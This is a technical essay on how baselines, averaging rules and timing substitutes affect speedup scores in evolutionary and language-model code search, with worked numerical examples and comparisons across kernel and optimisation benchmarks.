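On the largest of the four groups of workloads, the three mean speedups were 1.30, 1.20 and 0.92, so the choice of baseline determined whether the new kernel appeared faster or slower. Some of the lead over FlashAttention-4 also came from very short workloads, where the older software spends much of its time preparing to start the kernel. Using the fastest competing kernel for each workload gives a stricter baseline than any single program, but it is still fair because a user could write a short routine that picks the right kernel for each input.

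Library baselines are common in searches for faster kernels. *Metal-Sci* (2026), a benchmark for evolutionary search on Apple chips, scores programs by their speedup over Apple's own libraries. *AVO* (2026), which presents an evolutionary system from NVIDIA, compares its kernels with the reference implementations in FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark of code for running language models. On one of three tasks, AVO's kernels were 22% faster than those of the strongest rival search system but beat the reference on only 10.5% of the workloads. If the paper had compared AVO only with the rival, readers would not have known that the reference was usually faster.

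*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two speedups for one set of kernels, which a search system at Amazon wrote for SOL-ExecBench. The kernels were 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, which NVIDIA had already optimised, and 11.2 times as fast as the output of torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. The two speedups differ by a factor of about 2.5. Qu and colleagues attribute a factor of 2.11 to torch.compile being a weaker baseline and a factor of 1.19 to the faster clock of their GPUs. However, they timed both the kernels and torch.compile on those GPUs, so the clock should largely cancel out of the 11.2, and the weaker baseline probably explains nearly all of the gap.

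The clock matters more for the fitness score that guided Amazon's search. This score divided NVIDIA's published baseline times, recorded at 1,500 megahertz, by candidate times from GPUs running at up to 1,965 megahertz, which made the speedups about 19% too high on average. The mismatch has little effect on the candidates' ranking if the faster clock helps them all about equally, but a user would not see these speedups on either machine.

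### A baseline without its usual settings

A baseline can also be weak because its settings are wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Stanford, tested how much this had inflated results on KernelBench. The researchers took five answers from each of seven language models for each of the benchmark's 250 problems and kept each model's fastest correct one. They ran the kernels on NVIDIA H200 GPUs and excluded three problems whose correct output is always zero. The models generated each answer in a single turn, without feedback or the ability to build on earlier attempts, so the results show how a baseline can distort a speedup but not how an evolutionary search would have responded to a better baseline.

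KernelBench normally runs PyTorch with its default settings, which multiply 32-bit matrices at full precision. One line of code switches on TF32, which rounds the inputs slightly and runs the multiplication on Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip built for this work. TF32 can make large multiplications up to eight times faster, and Zhang and colleagues describe using it as routine in practice. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, a generated kernel could appear to beat PyTorch just by turning it on.

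Zhang and colleagues switched TF32 on in the baseline. They also added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs to catch kernels that worked only on the standard inputs. With both corrections, the mean speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. No model averaged a speedup above 1 at any of the three difficulty levels.

The next table gives the share of problems that each correction affected. A problem counts under TF32 if the change of baseline cut the speedup of any of the seven models by half or more. It counts under the hidden tests if any model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Because one model is enough, the shares for a single model would be lower.

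| Level | Problems | TF32 only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 16% | 26% | 0% | 58% |
| 2: chains of operations | 100 | 32% | 2% | 5% | 61% |
| 3: whole models | 50 | 10% | 2% | 2% | 86% |
| All | 250 | 21.2% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 64.8% |

At Level 2, where matrix multiplication often takes most of the time, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. At Level 1, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Many Level 1 problems contain no matrix multiplication, so TF32 doesn't affect them.

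The corrected figure may be too low. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 65% of the Level 2 problems, yet its mean was 0.85. If both numbers are right, its other correct kernels averaged 0.62 or less, so some were much slower than PyTorch. One problem consists of a matrix multiplication followed by four quick steps. GPT-5.5's kernel merged the quick steps, left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library and scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication took most of the time, so merging the other steps saved little. That would explain a score near 1, but not a kernel that took almost five times as long as the baseline.

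A likelier explanation is that the kernel's multiplication ran at full precision while the baseline's used TF32. Results in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses Tensor Cores by default, fit this explanation. In that format, merging the same steps scored 1.70, and GPT-5.5's Level 2 mean was 1.63. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to faster multiplication, which leaves the other steps with a larger share of the runtime. That may contribute, but it doesn't explain the 0.21. If other kernels had the same mismatch, the old baseline favoured kernels that used TF32, and the new one penalised kernels that did not.

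An evaluator should apply the same rules to the baseline and the candidates, and the prompt should state what precision is allowed. SOL-ExecBench does not fully meet this standard. To prevent cheating, it bars candidates from using CUDA streams, which let a GPU work on several tasks at once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep candidates from fully reproducing the baseline.

The comparison with PyTorch also showed differences in memory use, which speedup doesn't measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch. The share of problems on which its kernels saved memory fell from 82% at Level 1 to 64% at Level 2 and 36% at Level 3. Using more memory did not always make a kernel faster. One kernel from Gemini 3 Flash raised peak memory by 81% by storing rearranged copies of a model's weights, yet it ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed. An engineer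 who records the baseline's memory use along with its runtime can reject such candidates, or at least see how much extra memory a speedup requires.

### Updates that change the baseline

A baseline can become slower without anyone editing it. In early 2025, the developers of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, added a new interpreter and reported that it was 9 to 15% faster than the old one. They had compiled both with version 19 of Clang, which had a fault that slowed the old interpreter. Jin (2025), in *I'm Sorry for Python's tail-calling Interpreter's Results*, later put the real gain at about 3 to 5%.

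Nelson Elhage measured the effect with several compilers in *Performance of the Python 3.14 tail-call interpreter* (Made of Bugs). The speedups below, calculated from those measurements, compare the new interpreter with differently compiled versions of the old one.

| How the old interpreter was compiled | Speedup on an Intel server | Speedup on an Apple laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Clang 19 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
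| Clang 18 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Clang 19, with settings that avoid the fault | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The original measurement was accurate, and users who compiled Python with Clang 19 did get the larger gain. But most of that gain came from avoiding the compiler fault and would have disappeared once the compiler was fixed. Nobody could have seen this from the speedup alone, but runtimes stored with the compiler version would have shown that the old interpreter became 9% slower on the Intel server when its developers moved from Clang 18 to Clang 19.

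An update during a search causes a further problem because the archive then contains scores from before and after it. Suppose the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the leading program takes 50, for a speedup of 2. After a library update, the engineer times the baseline again and gets 80 milliseconds. The effect on the next candidate's score depends on how much the update also speeds up that candidate.

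| What the update speeds up | New candidate | Rank by runtime, against the leader's stored 50 ms | Rank by speedup, against the leader's stored 2 | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the baseline | 45 ms | First | Second (80/45 = 1.78) | First |
| Every program, by the same percentage | 44 ms | First | Second (80/44 = 1.82) | Second, as the leader now takes 40 ms |

Raw runtime ranks the programs correctly in the first case, and speedup does in the second. The baseline's new time is 80 milliseconds in both, so we can't use it to tell the cases apart. We can tell by timing the leader again, because it will still take 50 milliseconds in the first case but only 40 in the second.

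The simplest precaution is to freeze the software and the baseline time for the whole run. If an update is unavoidable, the engineer should time the baseline and the leading programs again, then recalculate the speedups. Even without an update, timing the baseline again can give a different result because of measurement noise, and mixing scores based on the old and new times can reverse the order of two close candidates.

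Benchmarks also change their baselines deliberately. Each SOL-ExecBench problem has a readable PyTorch program that defines the correct output and a separate, faster program that serves as the scoring baseline. NVIDIA has not released the faster programs, and Lin and colleagues plan to replace them as better ones appear. If a new baseline takes 50 milliseconds instead of 100 and the hardware limit is 10, the SOL score of an unchanged 50-millisecond program drops from 0.69 to 0.50. The benchmark's software records runtimes in milliseconds and calculates speedups and SOL scores afterwards for each release, so anyone who has kept the runtimes can rescore old results.

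Runtimes are not comparable if the task itself has changed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that many problems in the first version took only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measurement. The new version uses larger inputs, which raised the time for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

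Suppose starting a kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds and a new program halves the rest of the runtime. On the old ReLU problem, the total falls from 0.013 to 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.13. On the new problem, it falls from 6.97 to 3.49 milliseconds, a speedup of almost 2. Startup time can also exaggerate a speedup, if a program replaces several kernels with one and most of the time it saves is startup time. Speedups from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and no single factor can convert between them.

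A stricter correctness test can raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted numerical error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The mean covers only kernels that pass the test, and many of the kernels that failed the stricter one were slower than PyTorch. A fair comparison of the two averages would include only the problems solved under both tests.

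For each result, the engineer should store the runtimes of the candidate and the baseline, along with both programs, the workloads and the permitted error. She should also record the chip, its clock speed, and the versions of the driver, compiler and libraries. Lin and colleagues list most of these details for their experiments, including the driver version.

Oliaro and colleagues recorded the versions of the rival kernels but reported only ratios, because they had not fixed the clock speed of their GPUs. They timed each pair of programs one after the other on the same GPU, and the mean speedups from four separate sessions agreed to within 0.3%. Such ratios can be more reliable than runtimes measured on different days. Researchers still need the stored runtimes and version numbers to find out why a ratio has changed, and the stored programs let them repeat the comparison.

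### A baseline that moves with the search

Some searches compare each candidate with its parent, so the baseline changes as the search progresses. The resulting speedup shows whether the latest edit helped. It ranks children of the same parent in the same order as runtime does, but it can rank children of different parents in a different order. A child that cuts its parent's runtime from 80 to 64 milliseconds scores 1.25, while one that cuts it from 30 to 27 scores 1.11, so a search that selects on this score will prefer the program that takes more than twice as long. This happens even with one workload and perfect timing.

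Using the parent as the baseline can be misleading, as one lineage from Amazon's search shows. A kernel had reached 9.71 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline before the system replaced its central routine with one designed for newer hardware. The first attempt ran at only 1.52 times the baseline's speed. Its child reached 7.10, and the next program, which put the new routine into the best kernel found so far, reached 13.97. Measured against their parents, the first attempt would have scored 0.16 and its child 4.7. The child would have received a very high score even though it was still slower than the kernel from before the replacement.

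The low score of 0.16 would have been just as misleading, because the new routine became the basis for most later kernels, including the fastest. Slow ancestors were fairly common. Of the 235 winning kernels, 75 had one that was more than 10% slower than the best program available when the search built on it. This is a reason for a search to keep some slow programs, but the figures cover only successful lineages, so they don't show that slow parents are a better choice on average.

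Using the current best program as the baseline works well for detecting a new leader, because a score above 1 means the candidate was faster than every program before it. But if the archive keeps these scores permanently, they favour early discoveries. A program that lowers the record from 100 to 80 milliseconds scores 1.25, and a later one that lowers it from 80 to 76 scores only 1.05, so selecting by stored score would pick the slower program.

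A search can credit parents for good children without changing the baseline. The search in *GPU Forecasters* (2026) rewards every program for its speedup over a fixed reference, and also credits each parent for the reward of its best child. A slow program can therefore get credit for leading to a fast one, while all programs' rewards remain comparable.

### How errors accumulate

When the baseline moves, multiplying the gains from each step to get the total improvement also multiplies their errors. If a search accepts 20 edits and overstates each gain by 1%, it overstates the total by a factor of 1.01²⁰ = 1.22, or 22%. If each edit actually makes the program 2% faster, a program that started at 100 milliseconds takes 67 after 20 edits, but the recorded gains imply 55. The errors can also hide a decline. If each edit makes the program 0.5% slower but the evaluator records it as 0.5% faster,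 the recorded gain after 20 edits is about 10%, while the program's speed has fallen by about 10%.

When each child's speedup over its parent is multiplied along a lineage, timing errors accumulate only if the evaluator times each parent again for the comparison. If it reuses the parent's stored time, the intermediate times cancel. For runtimes of 100, 90 and 81 milliseconds, the product is (100/90) × (90/81) = 100/81, so an error in the 90-millisecond timing doesn't affect the result. Timing the parent again helps if the machine's speed changes during the search, because parent and child then run under nearly the same conditions.

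Random errors partly cancel when the gains from successive edits are multiplied. If each gain has an independent error of about 1%, the typical error after 20 steps is √20 × 1%, or about 4.5%. But a search keeps the edits that appear to help, so the accepted gains tend to be overestimates. Oliaro and colleagues saw an extreme case in ARSENAL, an autonomous system they built for comparison with KernelSeek. Its final champion was an exact copy of an earlier candidate. ARSENAL had timed the same code 54 times, and one result exceeded its 3% margin for noise. Multiplying the recorded gains would have counted this copy as an improvement. Timing the original and latest programs side by side at regular intervals avoids accumulating these errors, because it measures the total speedup in one comparison however many edits lie between them.

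### Relative fitness in coevolution

Coevolution, in which populations evolve by competing or bargaining with each other, also uses a moving standard. A strategy's score depends on its current opponents, so the score can fall when they improve, even if the strategy has not changed.

*Relative fitness and absolute fitness for co-evolutionary systems* (Jin and Tsang, 2005) studied this in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a bargaining game with alternating offers. Searches that used relative fitness found strategies close to those game theory predicts. Jin and Tsang used a separate absolute fitness to follow how the populations developed and to explain why they settled where they did.

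Relative fitness makes sense in a bargaining game because a strategy's value depends on the other player. A program's runtime doesn't depend on which other programs are in the archive, so a search for speed has no such reason to select on a moving baseline. Unlike an opponent, the parent doesn't adapt to the candidate and changes only when the search picks another program to rewrite. An absolute measure is useful for monitoring in both cases. In a search for speed, a series of 2% gains over successive parents looks the same whether the runtime has fallen from 100 to 67 milliseconds or the gains are only measurement errors.

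## Combining several workloads into one score

Most programs must handle more than one kind of input, so the evaluator has to combine several runtimes into one score. Runtime and speedup rank candidates in the same order on a single workload with a stored baseline, but they can produce different rankings on two or more workloads, even if the timing is perfect and the search uses only ranks.

Suppose the baseline takes 100 milliseconds on a long workload and 1 millisecond on a short one. Candidate A halves the runtime of the long workload and leaves the short one unchanged. Candidate B makes the short workload ten times as fast and leaves the long one unchanged. Candidate C is 1.9 times as fast on both.

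| Program | Long workload | Short workload | Total time | Arithmetic mean of speedups | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 ms | 1 ms | 101 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 50 ms | 1 ms | 51 ms | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| B | 100 ms | 0.1 ms | 100.1 ms | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| C | 52.6 ms | 0.53 ms | 53.2 ms | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by their number, n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of their reciprocals, which for B gives 2/(1/1 + 1/10) = 1.82. A has the lowest total time, B has the highest arithmetic and geometric means, and C has the highest harmonic mean. A search that always continued from the top-ranked program could therefore continue from any of the three, depending on the scoring rule.

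### What each rule rewards

Total time weights each workload by its duration. The long workload takes 99% of the baseline's time, so even cutting the short one's time to zero would save less than 1%. The means of speedups weight all workloads equally.

The harmonic mean limits how much a candidate can gain by speeding up only one workload. Even if B's runtime on the short workload fell to zero, its harmonic mean would only reach 2, because the unimproved long workload adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals. The arithmetic and geometric means have no such upper limit.

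The harmonic mean of speedups and the speedup in total time differ only in how they weight the workloads. The reciprocal of a speedup is the candidate's runtime as a fraction of the baseline's, and the harmonic mean weights these fractions equally. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting them by each workload's share of the baseline time instead gives exactly the speedup in total time. For A, this is 1/(100/101 × 1/2 + 1/101 × 1) = 101/51 = 1.98. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) derives the same formula as a generalisation of Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one part of a program to the time that part took.

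With the geometric mean, each workload's weight is the same whether candidates are scored on runtime or speedup. The three candidates' geometric mean runtimes are 7.1, 3.2 and 5.3 milliseconds, so B leads, as it does on speedup. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends the geometric mean because the mean speedup equals the ratio of the mean runtimes.

The rules also direct the search towards different next steps. The table shows how much each score rises if a child of B cuts 10% from one of B's two runtimes. It gives total time as a speedup over the baseline's total.

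| Score | 10% off the long workload | 10% off the short workload |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup in total time | +11% | +0.01% |
| Harmonic mean | +10% | +0.9% |
| Geometric mean | +5.4% | +5.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | +1.0% | +10% |

Under an arithmetic mean of speedups, further improvement raises the score most on the workload that already has the largest speedup, while under a harmonic mean it does so on the workload with the smallest. Under a geometric mean, the same percentage saving in runtime raises the score equally on any workload, so a search can keep raising its score by speeding up a workload that takes only a tenth of a millisecond.

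### The dispute over averaging normalised times

Long before evolutionary code search, computer designers often compared machines by dividing each machine's runtimes by those of a reference machine and averaging the results. With the arithmetic mean, the choice of reference can change which machine appears faster. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives an example in which two workloads take 1 and 1,000 seconds on computer A, and 10 and 100 seconds on computer B. Relative to A, B's times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so A appears 5.05 times as fast as B. Relative to B, A's times are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so B appears 5.05 times as fast as A.

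Changing the baseline can reorder candidates in a search in the same way. Suppose the engineer makes candidate B the new baseline. B's speedups become 1 and 1, A's become 2 and 0.1, and C's become 1.9 and 0.19. The arithmetic mean now ranks A first, with 1.05 against 1.045 for C and 1 for B. The harmonic mean, which previously ranked C first, now ranks B first.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. The ranking it produces does not depend on the reference machine, because changing the reference multiplies every machine's mean by the same number. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was "consistently wrong". He argued that the ultimate measure of performance is the time a computer needs for a given amount of work, and that the geometric mean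 does not track that time.

Smith illustrated this with figures from Fleming and Wallace's own article. Two programs make up 60% and 40% of the workload. They take 20 and 40 units of time on processor X, 10 and 80 on Y, and 40 and 20 on Z. The weighted arithmetic means are 28, 38 and 32, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which make Y the fastest. Fleming and Wallace had used the same figures to show that the arithmetic mean suits raw times, so they and Smith disagreed only about normalised times.

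The geometric mean may not correspond to any pattern of use. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 and 1,000 seconds on two programs, a second takes 10 and 100, and a third takes 20 on each. The geometric mean rates the first two as equal and the third as 1.58 times as fast. But the first two take the same total time only if users run the first program 100 times for every run of the second. Both computers would then take 1,100 seconds, while the third, which the geometric mean rates fastest, would take 2,020.

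Smith favoured the harmonic mean for rates such as operations per second. If every program does the same amount of work, the harmonic mean of the rates is the total work divided by the total time. The harmonic mean of speedups is different because each result is divided by a reference before averaging, which Smith warned against. In the opening example, his method selects A, and the harmonic mean of speedups selects C.

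Eeckhout revived the argument in 2024 with a paper titled *R.I.P. geomean speedup*, which recommends a harmonic mean instead of the geometric mean. Nematallah objects that this suits only programs that run one after another, where every second saved counts equally. His example is SPEC, a standard suite for comparing processors. One SPEC program takes 503 seconds on a particular server and another takes 113, but the first is not 4.5 times as important. He recommends the geometric mean when equal percentage improvements matter equally, and an average that follows total time when every second saved matters equally.

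This distinction explains much of the dispute, because Smith had a known amount of work in mind, which a benchmark suite does not represent. It gives weaker support to the geometric mean, because even if runtime is a poor guide to a program's importance, the programs may not be equally important. The effect of equal weighting also depends on which programs the suite's designers happened to include. If they add a near-copy of one program, that kind of work counts twice. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means for speedups of different programs, partly because the programs do not have equal weights.

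### How current benchmarks combine results

A benchmark may average results over the workloads of one task, over several tasks, or both. An average over workloads measures a single program, so a search can use it as a fitness score to decide which candidate to keep. An average over tasks is calculated the same way, but it measures the model or search system that wrote the programs, so a search can't use it to choose between candidates.

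Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, argue against using the arithmetic mean of speedups. In their example, one model's programs take twice as long as a rival's on 99 tasks but are 100 times as fast on one. The model's mean speedup is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100 = 1.495, which makes it look faster overall. The geometric mean would be 0.53 and the harmonic mean 0.51, so the example counts against the arithmetic mean more than against speedup. Their benchmark, EvalPerf, compares each program with a collection of AI-written solutions and scores it by the share it matches or beats. This score cannot exceed 100% on any task, so one extreme result cannot dominate the average.

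AlgoTune, a benchmark of tasks such as graph and matrix calculations, uses the harmonic mean of speedups across tasks. Dria's *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents* describes tests of OpenEvolve on 30 of these tasks and explains that this mean rewards consistent performance. The best run scored 2.04, even though its program for counting the connected parts of a graph had a speedup of 95.78. If that program had been no faster than its baseline, the score would still have been 1.91. Under an arithmetic mean, this one task would have added 3.19 to the score.

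The harmonic mean limited the effect of the 95.78 speedup on the result, which was useful because that speedup is doubtful. Dria attributes it mainly to a different order of visiting the graph's nodes, but the old and new programs both examine every node and connection once. Such a change could hardly make a program almost a hundred times as fast, so the baseline may not have been the program shown.

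With the harmonic mean, by contrast, one very slow program can greatly lower the overall score. If 29 of 30 programs became twice as fast and the last ran at a twentieth of its original speed, the score would be 0.87.

Some benchmarks count successes instead of averaging speedups. KernelBench's fast_p is the share of kernels that are correct and exceed a chosen speedup. GSO, a benchmark based on real code repositories, counts a task as solved if the program passes its tests and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, GSO takes the harmonic mean of the speedups on a task's test cases. It then applies the threshold to that mean, and the final score is the share of tasks solved. Under either measure, a huge speedup counts as only one success. GSO's threshold also excludes many, but not all, programs that exploit the tests.

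The share of successes is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold. In the opening example, C passes a threshold of 1.5 on both workloads, while A and B each pass it on one. At 2, A and B still pass on one workload each, and C passes on neither. At 5, only B passes on either workload.

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 957 tasks from scientific Python projects, with an average of 264.6 workloads per task. The projects' developers wrote the workloads to monitor their own software. With so many workloads, the benchmark can detect a change that speeds up one function and slows down others. It combines the speedups with a geometric mean and counts any workload whose correctness tests fail as a speedup of 1. A search would need a stricter rule, because under this one a broken program could tie with the original.

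With this many workloads, a large gain on one barely changes the average. Making one of 264 workloads a hundred times as fast raises the geometric mean by less than 2%. This may partly explain why the human experts' changes had an overall speedup of only 1.104 on the 108 tasks used for testing.

Sehgal and colleagues also rank AI agents by advantage, a measure of how much their speedups exceed the expert's. OpenHands with Claude 4.0 Sonnet ranked first of seven agents on advantage but sixth on speedup. They attribute this to a few easy tasks with large gains, which strongly influenced speedup and on which experts usually made large gains too. This explanation is hard to check from the formulas because they define advantage as a geometric mean of differences between speedups. These differences can be negative, and a geometric mean of negative numbers is generally undefined.

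The choice of mean also changed the leader on Accelerate Bench, which has 32 tasks that involve speeding up scientific applications. Its main score is the average share of runtime saved, with failures and slowdowns counted as zero. This score gives the same ranking as the harmonic mean speedup if failures and slowdowns count as speedups of 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 67.4%, against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, at 3.94 against 3.83. The provider's safety system had stopped three of Opus's runs, which counted as failures. Opus saved an average of 65.6% of runtime on its other 29 tasks, so these failures account for much of its deficit.

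The rule mattered less for judging individual programs. Liu, Li and colleagues examined 175 submissions that were at least 1.25 times as fast as their baselines in total time. Switching to the harmonic mean over workloads moved only four of them below 1.25, probably because each task's test inputs were of the same kind, so a change that helped one usually helped the others. Reversals could be much more common when an evaluator combines very different workloads.

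### Choosing the weights

If the engineer knows how often each workload occurs, she can multiply each workload's runtime by its frequency and add the results. She can then minimise this total or maximise the baseline's total divided by the candidate's, and both rank the candidates the same way. In the example, the best candidate depends on how many times the short workload runs for each run of the long one.

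| Runs of the short workload per run of the long one | Candidate with the lowest weighted total |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5.6 | A |
| 5.6 to 111 | C |
| More than 111 | B |

Unweighted total time counts one run of each workload, so it favours A. The harmonic mean of speedups is equivalent to counting 100 short runs per long run, the ratio at which both workloads take the same baseline time, so it favours C. The arithmetic and geometric means favour B, which is the right choice only if the short workload runs more than 111 times as often as the long one. A rough estimate of usage is often enough. For example, an engineer who expects between 10 and 50 short runs per long run can choose C.

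Using these weights assumes that a millisecond matters equally in every workload. If a customer waits for the short workload but the long one runs overnight, the engineer can give the short one extra weight. She should fix the weights before the search, because afterwards she could find weights that favour almost any candidate.

When usage is unknown, the harmonic mean is a reasonable default if neglecting a workload would cause serious problems. The evaluator can also return each workload's runtime as a separate score. A system that keeps the best program for each score, as the commercial version of AlphaEvolve does, would then keep both A and B. If a later candidate could combine their changes, it would take 50 and 0.1 milliseconds and beat all three programs under every rule. Google Cloud advises using at most five measures, so an engineer with hundreds of workloads would have to group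 them first.

A program can improve on any of these averages and still be slower on some workloads. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues note that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5. In their data, 102 of the 342 submissions that were faster in total time were slower on at least one workload, 28 of them by more than 5%. They point out that if no workload must slow down, the evaluator needs a separate check with a tolerance for measurement error.

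A strict check of this kind can reject good programs. On FormulaCode, the human experts' changes had the best overall speedup even though they caused large slowdowns on individual workloads. Part of those slowdowns may be measurement noise, because the lowest of hundreds of noisy speedups will often be below 1 even for an unchanged program. The engineer can apply the check only to workloads where a slowdown would do real harm and let the search trade off the rest.

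Without reliable usage data, the engineer should report the runtimes on each workload beside the combined score. For A, the engineer would publish the average along with A's runtimes of 50 and 1 milliseconds and the baseline's 100 and 1. A user who runs the short workload 200 times for each run of the long one can then work out that B would suit her better.

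## Measuring time directly or through a substitute

An evaluator can time a program with a clock, or it can measure something else that usually rises and falls with runtime. Substitutes are attractive because clock time also includes delays caused by other programs on the machine. But every substitute leaves out something that affects runtime, so a search can lower the measured number without lowering the runtime.

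A processor carries out a program as a series of instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Its clock ticks several billion times a second, and each tick is one cycle. For a program that runs on one processor core and never has to wait for its turn:

runtime = instructions × average cycles per instruction / cycles per second

A program that executes 100 million instructions at an average of 0.8 cycles each needs 80 million cycles, which take 20 milliseconds at 4 billion cycles per second. An instruction count includes only the number of instructions. A cycle count also reflects the cycles per instruction, and measured time reflects both of these and the clock speed.

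| Instrument | Cost | Repeatability | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | One run | Poor on a busy machine | Nothing, but it adds delays from other programs |
| Processor time | One run | Somewhat better | Waiting for disks and networks, gains from using more cores |
| Cycle counter | One run | Better, because clock speed matters less | Waiting, changes in clock speed |
| Instruction counter | One run | Almost exact | How long each instruction takes |
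| Energy counter | One run, with some overhead | Depends on the hardware | Speed, except through its effect on energy |
| Simulated cycles | Far longer than a normal run | Exact for most programs | Whatever the simulator simplifies |
| Analytical cost model | No run at all | Exact | The actual data and most delays in fetching it |

### Clocks, counters and simulators

Wall-clock time is the time between a program's start and its end, which is what a user experiences. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested its reliability by using Hyperfine, a timing tool, to compare 500 pairs of identical programs. The mean measured speedup was 1.12, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Part of the excess over 1 in the mean comes from using the arithmetic mean, which turns opposite errors of 0.8 and 1.25 into an average of 1.025. The 1.91 is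 more worrying for a search, because a search selects the highest scores.

Processor time is the operating system's record of how long the processor worked on the program. It excludes time spent waiting for a disk or for other programs to finish, and it adds up the time worked by all cores. A program that splits 20 milliseconds of work evenly among four cores finishes in about 5 milliseconds, but its processor time is still 20 milliseconds, so minimising processor time does not reward parallel code.

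Modern processors also contain counters for events such as cycles and completed instructions, which the Linux tool perf can read. Liu, Xie and colleagues chose the instruction count for their EvalPerf benchmark. Repeated runs of a program differed by at most a few hundred instructions, while most of the benchmark's computations can take billions. The count can still change between machines with different hardware or software. EvalPerf's final scores varied by no more than 0.4% across four machines, but these scores depend on a program's position among reference solutions, which a small change in the count rarely alters.

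Energy is a looser substitute because it equals average power multiplied by time. A program that draws 20 watts for 20 milliseconds uses 0.4 joules. A parallel version that draws 50 watts for 10 milliseconds uses 0.5 joules, so it ranks worse on energy even though it is twice as fast. Harman and Petke (2015) point out in *GI4GI* that energy readings also depend heavily on the hardware. They proposed running an evolutionary search before the main one to improve the fitness function for the particular machine.

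A simulator imitates the processor in software and counts the cycles a program takes. The best known is gem5, an open-source simulator that Shypula and colleagues used instead of a clock. A deterministic program gets the same cycle count on every run. However, simulation requires a lot of computation. Shypula and colleagues ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label their collection of programs, and excluded test inputs that would have taken more than two minutes each. A search that excludes such inputs does not test how its candidates handle large inputs. *ECO* (2025) describes another code-optimisation system that uses gem5. The system's developers reduced their dataset because of the computation required. Liu and colleagues add that simulators are awkward to use with Python.

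Simulated scores are only comparable if the simulated computer is set up the same way each time. Pai, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reproducible and Standardized Computer Architecture Simulation with gem5*, ran a set of standard programs with and without systemd, the software that starts a Linux system's services. The number of instructions in the measured part of each program differed by 0.2 to 1.3% between the two set-ups. Removing systemd makes a simulated x86 computer boot as much as seven times faster, but doing so halfway through a search could shift scores by as much as a small improvement to the code would.

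Analytical cost models need much less computation because they predict a program's speed from its code without running it. *DiffTune* (2020) describes Intel's IACA, which engineers use to find slow spots in short pieces of code, and similar models that the compiler framework LLVM uses to choose between versions of the code it generates. Such models suit short, regular passages. In a longer program, it may be impossible to tell from the code alone how often a loop will repeat or whether the processor will find its data in cache or in slower memory.

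### A comparison of fitness measures in MAGPIE

Bouras, Hanna and Petke (2025), in *Optimised fitness functions for automated improvement of software's execution time*, compared many of these measures in an actual search. They used MAGPIE, an older kind of search tool that works without a language model. MAGPIE deletes, inserts and replaces pieces of source code, and can also change numerical constants, program settings and compiler options (Blot and Petke, 2022, *MAGPIE*). The inserted code normally comes from elsewhere in the same program.

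Bouras and colleagues began with 21 substitutes for execution time, including hardware counters, energy readings and a custom measure that weights instructions by the cycles they take. They then used the 13 most promising, along with time, as fitness functions on seven benchmarks. Cycles gave the best overall results, 5.1% better than time. The weighted measure was the best for tuning program settings in MAGPIE, and energy did well in some cases, but their overhead made both more suitable for long searches. In short searches, low-overhead measures such as time worked well.

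Cycle counts probably did better because they exclude some of the clock's noise but still include the delays that an instruction count misses. The advantage is small, and the experiments used only one processor model, so it may not hold on other machines.

The study also tested up to five samples per candidate, using the median as the score, and found that three was the best compromise. More samples make each score more reliable but leave time for fewer candidates. A search with time for 3,000 runs can test 3,000 candidates once, 1,000 three times or 600 five times. According to William Langdon's notes on Bouras and colleagues in his bibliography of genetic programming, the best number also depended on the search method. MAGPIE's local search, which improves one program step by step, did better with the median of three, while its genetic programming, which evolves a population, did best with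 a single sample.

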